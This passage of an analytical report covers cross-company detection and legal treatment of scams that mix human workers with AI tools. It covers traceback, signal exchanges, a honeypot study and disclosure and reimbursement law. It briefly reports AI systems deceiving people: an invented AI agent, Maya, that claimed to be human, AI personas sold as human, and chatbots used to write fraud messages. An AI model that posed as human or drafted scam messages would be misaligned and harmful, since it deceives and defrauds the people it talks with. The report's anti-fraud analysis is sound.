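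The group ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and sometimes combined them. A dating persona might build trust and then suggest trading in gold. Other workers posed as police and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. A bank that sorted its fraud reports by type would probably have filed the gold investor and the person who paid the fine separately, although the group's ChatGPT accounts connected the two cases.

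WhatsApp and OpenAI had different parts of the evidence. WhatsApp encrypts its chats, but it has the accounts and whatever users report. OpenAI had the text of messages that workers wrote or translated with ChatGPT before sending them. OpenAI does not say what WhatsApp's lead contained, but the case shows that an encrypted service can start such an investigation.

OpenAI passed further signals to other companies and to the authorities, but does not report what the recipients did with them. The total losses are unknown. The scammers' messages suggest that they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets and include references to individual victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses. The scammers also told victims to send screenshots of their transfers as proof of payment. These screenshots connect a chat to a bank account, so any that victims still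 have are some of the most useful evidence in the case.

The same ChatGPT accounts contained signs of forced labour. Users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances. This adds a risk to sharing signals, because an account used to send thousands of fraudulent messages may carry the name or phone number of someone who was not free to stop. A bank or police force that treats the signal as proof of guilt could punish that person again after they escape. It would be safer to report that the account was used for fraud without claiming to know who controlled it.

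An earlier case shows how one company's records can add to another's. OpenAI found scammers who texted people in the United States and invited them to WhatsApp groups. Anyone who joined saw six accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as more or less confident investors. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one request, so OpenAI had all six parts together, while WhatsApp had six accounts that appeared to disagree. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages blaming the ban on a competitor's false reports.

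In 2026, Anthropic similarly shared details from its dating-app investigation with Apple and Google, which run the app stores, and with the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

### Following a phone call backwards

Phone companies link their records more formally, through a process called traceback. A call often passes through several companies, and each one knows only which company handed it the call, so traceback reconstructs the route one step, or "hop", at a time.

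Suppose a scammer phones Ruth. A consortium of US phone companies, which the government has approved to trace such calls, asks Ruth's carrier where the call came from. The carrier checks its records and enters the name of the company that passed it the call in a secure online portal. The consortium then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the company whose customer made the call or one that can't or won't answer. If it finds the originating company, it asks that company to identify the customer and explain what it has done about the calls.

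Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each phone company that had carried a call, according to the FCC's December 2025 report to Congress. Since January 2024, FCC rules have required phone companies to answer tracing requests within 24 hours. Bercu (2025) said in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* that traces that used to take months now take hours or days. Bercu runs the consortium that traces these calls and was asking Congress to support it, but the rule makes his claim plausible. If a call passed through five companies and each took the full 24 hours to answer, the trace would take five days.

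The consortium, the Industry Traceback Group (2025), reported an average of 4.9 hops for 2024. It traced 3,606 suspected robocalls and 1,408 live scam calls, more than twice as many live calls as in 2023. In 69% of completed traces, the originating company warned the caller or cut off service, down from 84% the year before. That figure combines warnings with cut-offs and excludes traces that reached a dead end, so the share of all traces that stopped a caller must be lower.

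Traces continue to hit dead ends. In 2024, 77 companies failed to answer at least three requests each, and the group saw more companies claim they could not find the call on their networks. In about 7% of completed traces, the originating company said someone had broken into its customer's account or system.

Traceback suits mixed pipelines because it works the same way whether the voice belonged to a person, a recording or an AI agent. Bercu describes a pilot in which banks report calls that falsely display their numbers, and the group traces the calls and helps identify other people the scammers may have called. Bercu says the pilot has had a real impact but gives no figures. The group also does "trace-forwards", which identify who answers a number that a scammer has told people to call.

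### What a verified number proves

Authenticating a caller's number does not verify what the caller says. In the US system, STIR/SHAKEN, a phone company attaches a digital signature to a call. At the highest level of assurance, level A, the company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number displayed. A scammer who calls from his own properly registered number can therefore pass this check without falsifying anything.

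The signature can also be wrong. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary election, Lingo Telecom put level A signatures on robocalls that used a cloned voice to spread disinformation to voters. The calls displayed a number that belonged to someone other than Lingo's customer. The signatures therefore identified the wrong caller, and blocking that number would have blocked an innocent person.

*ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by TransNexus, a company that sells call-authentication software, reports about 75 traces that involved a false number with a level A signature. In about 45 traces, such calls came from a hacked calling platform. According to *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026), scammers can also get around the system by breaking into a business's internal phone system or by using SIM boxes, devices that make calls from many mobile numbers at once. Either method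 makes the calls look as if they come from ordinary customers.

Many calls carry no signature. TNS's *SIM Boxing and Other Evolving Tactics Exploit Non-IP Traffic* reports that in the first half of 2025, the largest US carriers signed 84% of the calls they exchanged, while 21% of calls from smaller carriers had a signature. An accurate signature helps a traceback by identifying a company near the start of the route. But investigators still have to check it, because a company further along sometimes adds the signature instead.

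Bercu told Congress that complaints to the FTC about robocalls had fallen by more than 70% by mid-2025. Traceback probably contributed, along with call blocking and prosecutions, but total fraud losses had risen by 25% to 30% in the previous year. Bercu's explanation is that scammers now make fewer calls and choose their targets more carefully. If so, counting calls or complaints would miss much of the remaining harm.

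Stricter blocking also affects honest callers. The FCC acknowledges that people may miss appointment reminders and security alerts because they ignore a legitimate business's calls or see them marked as spam. In September 2026 the FCC set out plans for a public scorecard of phone companies that would include how often they block legitimate calls. That would give a carrier a reason to count the callers it has wrongly blocked as well as the scammers it has stopped.

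Traceback needs only call records, so nobody has to listen to a conversation, but the records still reveal who called whom. Bercu says that privacy rules can stop phone companies from using or sharing data that might help identify fraud, and he wants Congress to protect them legally when they use or share it. That protection could cover one reported call at a time, as traceback does, or it could let companies search everyone's calling history for suspicious patterns. The broader search would intrude much more on privacy, and nobody has yet measured its benefit.

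### Exchanges for shared signals

Unlike traceback, which starts with one call, signal exchanges collect identifiers from many cases and distribute them. The Global Signal Exchange, a non-profit clearing house that Google helped to found, opened in January 2025 with 40 million web addresses and domains. Google Cloud Community's *Let's stop chasing ghosts* reports that it later grew to more than a billion signals from over 50 data feeds, and SecurityBrief UK reports that it has since reached 95 feeds. Some of the newest feeds come from people who deliberately keep scammers talking. The exchange uses AI to extract details such as web addresses from screenshots that the public sends to these people.

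Britain's National Crime Agency provided the clearest example of what a few signals can do when it shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses. Google connected them to a cluster of Gmail accounts run by an organised criminal network. New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026) reports that this led to action against nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites, or roughly 550 accounts for each address supplied.

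The exchange published this case study itself, and presumably chose one that went well. The count also depends on how accurately Google decided which accounts belonged to the network. If 1% of the accounts belonged to innocent people, the action would have wrongly affected about 500 people. Losing an email account can also lock someone out of their bank and other services.

Other members also report large numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Meta removed more than 30,000 fraudulent accounts, pages and other items from Facebook and Instagram solely because of signals from Singapore's government technology agency, according to SecurityBrief UK. Microsoft has taken in 160 million signals for its automated defences. Neither number measures how much money people avoided losing to scams, because a scammer can replace a deleted page in minutes and a signal may describe something the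 company had already blocked.

In 2026 eleven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Match Group, signed an accord to share intelligence about scams. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* reports that the companies will both contribute to a shared exchange and draw on it. The exchange also includes financial firms, but the accord alone would not connect Ruth's advert to her payment, because none of the eleven signatories is a bank or a phone company.

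Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, a government body that opened in July 2023, sends each kind of trace to a company that can act on it. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

- more than 8,400 websites sent for assessment, which led to the removal of over 7,500 web addresses
- more than 7,000 suspected scam links on Facebook, sent to Meta
- 844 Gmail addresses and 2,098 adverts, sent to Google
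- 4,246 phone numbers and 921 sender names used in text messages, sent to phone companies

The phone companies received more than four times as many referrals as in 2024. Except for those on websites, these figures count requests, not successful action.

Australia also has the best figures on losses, because the Centre combines reports from banks, police and others and removes duplicates where it can. Reported losses peaked at A$3.1 billion in 2022, then fell to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. They rose 7.8% to A$2.18 billion in 2025, still about 30% below the peak.

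Most of the fall came after the Centre opened, which fits the view that sharing helped. But banks and phone companies were adding their own protections over the same period, and nobody has compared Australia with a similar country without such a centre. The bank data also became harder to compare in 2025, when the organisation that supplies it stopped naming the banks included. The figures therefore can't show how much of the fall came from shared signals.

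The trend in early 2026 is also uncertain. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* reports that losses recorded by Scamwatch, a public reporting service and one of the Centre's main sources, were 17% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. But losses to relationship scams rose to A$7.5 million, and the Centre warns against reading too much into a single quarter.

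Some scammers may have switched from text messages to online contact. Reports of scams that began with a text message fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, while losses from scams that began online rose 21%, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. Australia's new law will place duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, but CHOICE's *Scams getting worse where new protections won’t apply* argues that criminals are moving towards online contact methods the law does not cover. The figures fit that explanation, but online scams might have grown even if texting had stayed as easy.

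How much privacy people lose when companies share data depends on whose details the data contains. A list of fraudulent domains contains nothing about Ruth, so her bank could not learn from it that she had clicked on one of them. To connect her click to her payment, companies would have to share information about her, including where she had been online and whom she had been talking to. A shared list of payee accounts would avoid most of this, because her bank could check the adviser's account against reports from other victims without learning anything about the advert or the chat.

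Even that list would need a way to correct mistakes. An accurate warning can become false when a phone company gives the number to a new customer, and a warning can be false from the start if a scammer displayed someone else's number. A mistake that would otherwise affect one account at one company could spread to every member of the exchange. Warnings should therefore expire, and each should include who reported it so that a wrongly blocked person knows where to appeal.

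### Detection on the target's phone

Ruth's phone is the only place where the advert, both chats and the payment can all appear, and it displays encrypted messages in readable form. Software on the phone could check for signs of a scam and warn her without sending the text to anyone. A detector inside the messaging app would have no access to the advert or the chatbot, but one built into the phone's operating system could in principle check for signs across apps.

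The main privacy objection is that such software reads conversations that encryption was supposed to keep between two people. A warning that stays on Ruth's phone is a limited intrusion, especially if she chose to turn the detector on. An automatic report to a company or the police is much more serious, because a third party would learn about the messages' contents even though they were encrypted in transit. Whoever controlled the detector could also change what it looked for, and a government might demand that it search for political speech. The person at the other end of the chat may not have agreed to any of this.

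Keeping the warning private also has a drawback, because it doesn't protect the adviser's next target. WhatsApp's Scam Alert partly avoids the choice by returning only anonymous totals, but these can't identify a particular scammer. A better compromise may be to warn Ruth and then let her decide whether to report the chat. Some victims will trust the adviser and refuse, so companies would receive fewer reports than an automatic system would send.

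False alarms are also easier to tolerate when only the user sees them. The conversation detector that Adnan and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary honest chats. At that rate, someone who began ten new conversations in a year would have about a 24% chance of getting at least one false warning. A false warning on a phone would be a nuisance, and people who got several might start to ignore them. The same error rate would be unacceptable if each warning automatically suspended the other person's account.

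### Posing as the target

Researchers can record a scam from the target's side, without reading anyone else's private messages, by posing as the target. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a University of California San Diego system that does this with language models. The researchers created 37 fictional people with consistent life stories and artificial selfies, gave them accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, and waited for scammers to write first.

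Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the system held conversations with 568 of them. The conversations averaged 44.3 messages and 7.8 days, and the longest lasted 46 days. The averages exclude conversations of fewer than ten turns, so they describe scammers who stayed interested, not the typical first contact.

Scammers asked to move to another app in 63.4% of conversations, most often to WhatsApp. They first mentioned another app after a median of 11 messages and gave a phone number after 24. Payment details came much later, with cryptocurrency addresses appearing after a median of 74 messages. The original social network would therefore often have the first approach and the phone number, while only the private app would have the payment details. CHATTERBOX could link the two conversations because it asked for the scammer's number, then messaged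 that number on WhatsApp as the same fictional person.

Only about a third of the conversations moved to another platform. This probably understates how often real targets follow a scammer, since the system could use only WhatsApp and the personas shared eight accounts there. Conversations that moved had a median of 55 or 73 messages, depending on where they began, compared with about 20 for those that stayed. The researchers link the move to deeper engagement, but part of the gap would exist anyway, because a conversation that ends after 15 messages often ends before the scammer gives a phone number.

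The transcripts contain a few accidental signs of AI use. One scammer sent a line about liking sincere communication with the words "please improve this sentence" attached, apparently an instruction meant for a chatbot. Four of the 13 audio files were AI-generated clips of Elon Musk's voice. These signs show that some scammers used AI, but not how many, because a worker who pastes only the chatbot's reply leaves no such clue.

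The study has other limitations. The personas wrote only in English and came across as lonely and trusting. They also never paid, so the transcripts end before any money is transferred. But the method is cheap, with the system's language model costing about $2 a day at its busiest. The Australian phone company TPG Telecom is testing a related idea, using chatbots to keep phone scammers talking and extract information from them.

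The researchers were deceiving people who had not agreed to take part. Their university's ethics board approved this and judged the risk minimal. To avoid misleading innocent strangers, the team never had its personas start a conversation, required a person to approve the first ten exchanges with each new contact, and ended any conversation that did not clearly look like a scam. The researchers also removed contact details from their transcripts. A system that supplied evidence to an exchange between companies would have to keep some of those details, so any mistake about who was a scammer would do more harm.

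Fictional targets could also harm trafficked workers, because chatting for weeks with someone who never pays takes up time the workers need to meet their quotas. Seven weeks of research probably made little difference to any one person. If a phone company used thousands of such chatbots to waste scammers' time, the harm could be much greater, and it would affect the workers before their managers.

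## How the law treats work divided between people and machines

Some laws protect people specifically from machines, for example by letting them refuse recorded calls or by requiring chatbots to identify themselves. These laws are hard to apply when a person and a machine share the work. US regulators faced this problem with telemarketers years before software could hold a conversation.

### Live agents and recorded voices

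In the US, the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule bans most sales calls that deliver a "prerecorded message" unless the person called has agreed in writing. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which the FCC administers, bans most calls to homes and cellphones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without consent. Neither mentions soundboard agents, who listen to a call and choose which recording to play.

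In 2009, FTC staff accepted soundboards, relying on a telemarketing company's assurance that its agents heard every word and decided every reply. The staff withdrew that approval in a 2016 letter because agents were running several calls at once and because a soundboard call delivers a prerecorded message no matter who selects it. The second reason applies even to a careful agent handling one call at a time. Such agents may have been rare. A trade group representative told the staff that no call center would find soundboards worth the cost at one call per agent, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018).

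The Soundboard Association, a trade group, sued and lost in the district court. In April 2018 the appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether soundboard calls are prerecorded. The majority held that the letter gave only the staff's opinion and did not bind the Commission, so there was no final decision for a court to review. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mauro and Coyle, 2019, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*). Companies were left with a warning from the officials who enforce the rule and no ruling on whether they were right.

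In 2020, the FCC ruled that the ban in the law it enforces still applies when an agent selects the recordings. The Florida soundboard company Yodel and an alarm company had asked for the ruling.

### Autodialers and AI voices

The TCPA also restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a device is an autodialer only if it can store or produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator. Courthouse News reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion rejected a broader reading partly because it would have covered virtually all modern cell phones.

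Software that only works through a list of leads will often fall outside this definition. If a marketer sold an American's details to a call center like those in Scam Empire and a person there phoned the American, the call would probably involve neither an autodialer nor an artificial voice. The Do Not Call rules and laws against fraud could still apply.

Since Duguid, whether a call uses an artificial voice has mattered more than how the software dialed. In February 2024 the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial" because "a person is not speaking them". Callers who use them need consent, and the FCC allowed no exception for technology that offers the equivalent of a live agent. The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for the call. The ruling did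 not require callers to say that the voice is AI, but the FCC (2024) proposed such a requirement later that year.

The ruling clearly covers a voice agent that holds the whole conversation, but it does not mention accent tools or live translation. An accent tool changes the sound of a person's speech. In live translation, a person supplies the meaning but software may produce every sound the listener hears, so "artificial" describes live translation more naturally than it describes an accent tool.

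### How far courts must follow the FCC

Courts now give the FCC's interpretations less weight than they did in 2024. Seven federal appeals courts had held that trial courts must follow the FCC's orders on the TCPA, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025). The Supreme Court rejected that view 6–3 in McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson on June 20, 2025. Trial courts must now interpret the law themselves and give the FCC's view "appropriate respect", according to Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts*.

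Some courts have since departed from the FCC's positions. The Fifth Circuit decided that the FCC had no authority to require written consent for recorded sales calls, because the statute does not require it (Duane Morris, *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*). In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that text messages are not "telephone calls" in private Do Not Call lawsuits. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the decision does not affect claims about autodialers and artificial voices. According to ZwillGen's *The Rest is Still Unwritten* (2026), courts are still split over which FCC rules go beyond the statute.

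TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argues that callers still need consent to use AI voices. That is probably right for fully synthetic speech, because the statute itself uses the word "artificial". The FCC also cited a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision that described an artificial voice as including a human-like sound "originated by artificial intelligence". A court could reach the same result without deferring to the FCC.

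The law is less certain when a call is handed off partway through. In a January 2026 case about text messages with video files attached, the Ninth Circuit held that the TCPA restricts a recorded voice only when the caller uses it to start the call. A dissenting judge thought the law covered any call that played such a voice at any point, according to Orrick (2026). If courts apply the majority's reasoning to ordinary calls, a caller would need consent to open with a recording and then hand off to a human closer, but might not need it if a person says hello and then switches to a voice agent.

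California has long required that second order for some automated calls. A live person must introduce the call and ask permission before playing the recording, so that the listener can choose whether to hear it. Since 2025, the person must also say if the recording uses an artificial voice.

On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI voices in calls to cellphones without the recipient's consent. The group expected to reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warned of deepfakes that imitate familiar voices. By the time comments closed on October 19, an FCC spokesperson had said the agency had no plans to issue an order,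 according to *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A smaller change took effect on November 25, 2026. Companies that send automated informational calls, such as appointment reminders, may now name a single way to withdraw consent, such as pressing a key or using a website. The law firm Wiley describes the change in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. If someone asks a staff member to stop the calls instead of using the named method, the request may not count.

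### Who must disclose a chatbot

European law regulates the conversation with AI as well as the call. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design their systems so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. The duty does not apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they were dealing with AI.

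Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, delayed this duty until December 2 for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they cover divided work in unusual detail. They exclude customer service staff who use AI to help them write, and automated translation tools. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the provider must disclose the AI ones "unless those AI outputs have been properly reviewed and sent by humans". The provider does not avoid this duty just because a person could step in.

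Under the guidelines, an AI agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. Maya, the invented AI agent that sold Daniel a bond, told him it was a real person, which Article 50(1) is meant to prevent. If the investment firm had bought the agent ready-made under a supplier's name, the supplier would have had to design it to disclose that it was an AI, whoever used it; the firm would have had that duty if it had built the agent itself.

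In Ruth's case, the scammers built the chatbot on someone else's model, so in the EU they would be the provider. The legal duty to disclose would therefore fall on them, the party least likely to obey it. The Commission encourages model companies to help with disclosure, but Article 50 does not explicitly apply to a general-purpose model by itself.

Deployers, who use an AI system in their work, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes under Article 50(4). This could cover the face-swapped video calls that scam compounds hire people to make, even though a real person is on the call. Under these rules, a phone company that uses a chatbot to waste scammers' time might also have to make the chatbot disclose that it is AI, unless the law authorises the system to detect or prevent crime.

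California's bot law, in force since July 2019, bans using a bot with "intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" in order to deceive them about the content and encourage a sale or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not made by a person. The law applies to whoever uses the bot and puts no duty on the platform that carries the messages. Users who clearly disclose the bot are not liable.

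In 2026 California added a law on companion chatbots, which covers software that can sustain a social relationship. The software's operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The studio that advertised its AI dating personas as human would be an obvious target if it had users in California, but collecting damages from a studio in China could be difficult.

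### Applying the rules to the four arrangements

This table shows how the law probably applies, since courts have not ruled on most of these cases. The US column assumes a phone call, because the TCPA's rule on voices does not cover written chat. The California column refers to the 2019 bot law.

| Arrangement | US consent rule for artificial or recorded voices | EU duty to disclose AI interaction | California bot law |
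|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Applies | Applies to the provider | Applies if the user of the bot has the required intent |
| Automation first, then a person | Applies if the automated voice starts the call; blurred if a person starts it | Applies to the AI's part; removed once a person takes over | Applies to a separate chatbot account; blurred if both use one account |
| AI-assisted operator | Removed if the person speaks; applies if software speaks the replies | Removed if the person properly reviews and sends each message | Probably removed, because a person is behind the messages |
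| Software works, person steps in when needed | Applies if the call starts with the software's voice | Applies to messages that no person properly reviewed | Blurred; depends on how much the person does |

The rules differ most on how to treat a person who chooses from prepared replies. The FCC treats a soundboard agent's call as a recorded call, because its rule concerns the voice the listener hears. The Commission's guidelines exclude a message that a person has properly reviewed and sent. The gig workers on the dating apps, who tapped one of three suggested replies, fall between these two cases. A worker who read the conversation and rejected bad suggestions might satisfy the Commission, but one who tapped the first option all day probably should not. A regulator would need the software's logs to know which the worker had done.

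### Liability for helping a fraud

Other rules apply whether a person or a machine contacted the victim. The Telemarketing Sales Rule makes it illegal to give substantial help to a seller or telemarketer if the helper "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the seller or telemarketer is breaking the rule's main provisions. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an order making a payment processor jointly liable for about $1.7 million. The processor had opened merchant accounts for a telemarketing scheme that falsely promised to lower credit card interest rates.

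This standard fits a divided operation well because a company does not escape liability by refusing to look. For example, investigators disagree about how much the marketers who sold leads to the Scam Empire call centers knew. Under the US rule, investigators could try to show that a marketer had noticed the warning signs and chosen not to ask, even if they had no message in which the marketer admitted knowing about the fraud. They would still have to prove this separately for each company. Because the rule covers selling by telephone, it would also miss most of Ruth's case.

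Phone companies have duties that apply even without proof that they knew about a particular fraud. They must submit plans for limiting illegal robocalls to an FCC database, and the agency can remove companies that break the rules. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company that is no longer listed. The FCC (2026) has proposed stricter filing requirements, which it describes as part of acting at "every stage of a call's lifecycle".

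### Making companies prevent scams or repay victims

Britain comes closest to reimbursing scam victims regardless of how the scam worked. Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. A firm can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable, and can deduct up to £100.

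If Ruth sent her £4,000 to someone else's UK account, she would probably get at least £3,900 back, and each bank would pay about £1,950. It would not matter whether the adviser was a person, a chatbot or both. But the rule would not cover the money if she first sent it to an account she controls, such as one at a cryptocurrency exchange, and then passed it to the scammer.

The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back 86% of the money lost in covered cases during the rule's first three months. The rule therefore moved losses from victims to payment firms, but the repayment rate is not evidence that it reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banking trade body, reported that losses to this kind of scam rose by 12% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while the number of cases fell by 8%. Without a comparable country that lacked the rule, it is impossible to tell from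 these figures what would have happened without it.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers more of the target's path. Parliament passed it in February 2025, and it is intended to apply first to banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, report what they learn and respond to victims. They face penalties of more than A$50 million for serious breaches. A victim can seek compensation from several companies through one complaints body, which could compare the advert, the messages and the payment.

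Ruth would have to show that a company had failed in its duties, not just that she had been defrauded. The duties bind a sector only after the government formally designates it. When CHOICE responded to the 2025 loss figures, it still described the protections as new and yet to apply. The duties therefore cannot have caused the large fall in Australian losses between 2022 and 2024.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, assigns scam losses in a fixed order. If a bank failed in a listed duty, such as sending an immediate alert about a transaction, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but a phone company failed to block suspicious text messages, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. This order avoids arguments over how to divide blame, but the framework covers only certain phishing scams in which the criminal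 makes a payment the victim did not authorise. Ruth approved her transfer, so the framework would not compensate her.

Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict a person's transactions for up to 30 days at a time if they believe the person is about to send money to a scammer. This could help when a victim trusts the closer more than she trusts her bank. But it also takes away an adult's control of her own money, and the police could be wrong.

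The EU's new payment rules put some responsibility on online platforms. Under a deal that negotiators reached in November 2025, banks must refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank. In other cases, a bank can be liable if it lacked the required fraud protections. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it may have to repay the bank. Companies get a transition period before the rules apply, so there are no results yet. Ruth's adviser did not pose as her bank, so her refund would depend on whether her bank lacked the required protections.

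### Disclosure or responsibility for the outcome

Disclosure lets people decide how far to trust a conversation before they lose anything, and it puts very little burden on an honest company. Violations can also be easier to prove than fraud. The FCC could fine the car-warranty callers without establishing whether the contracts were worthless.

The main objection is that a mixed pipeline can obey a disclosure rule and still deceive people. If Ruth's chatbot had said it was AI, she would probably have carried on, since many honest companies use chatbots. The adviser was a thief, but he was also human, so he would have had nothing to disclose under the rule. The label on the chatbot might even have made him more convincing, if Ruth assumed that anything without a label came from an honest person.

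Companies can be held responsible for the outcome regardless of who typed the message. Holding them responsible gives them a reason to look for scams they could otherwise ignore, and sharing the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to check who is opening accounts. It also puts less of the burden on the target, who may be lonely, frightened or under a closer's influence.

The main objection here is that companies will protect themselves in ways that harm honest customers. Suppose a missed scam costs Ruth's bank £2,000, and a £10 phone call to the customer would always stop it. The bank would save money by calling whenever the chance of a scam was above 0.5%. Just above that threshold, about 199 of every 200 customers it delayed would be honest. The bank's calculation would not include the loss to a house buyer who missed a deadline because of such a call.

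The objection is stronger when the company that pays had little chance to see the fraud. Many of Britain's bank-transfer scams begin on Meta's services, yet the British rule makes payment firms cover the whole reimbursement. Australia's approach is fairer in this respect because the advertising platform can also be liable, but it is slower for the victim because someone has to work out which company failed and at which step.
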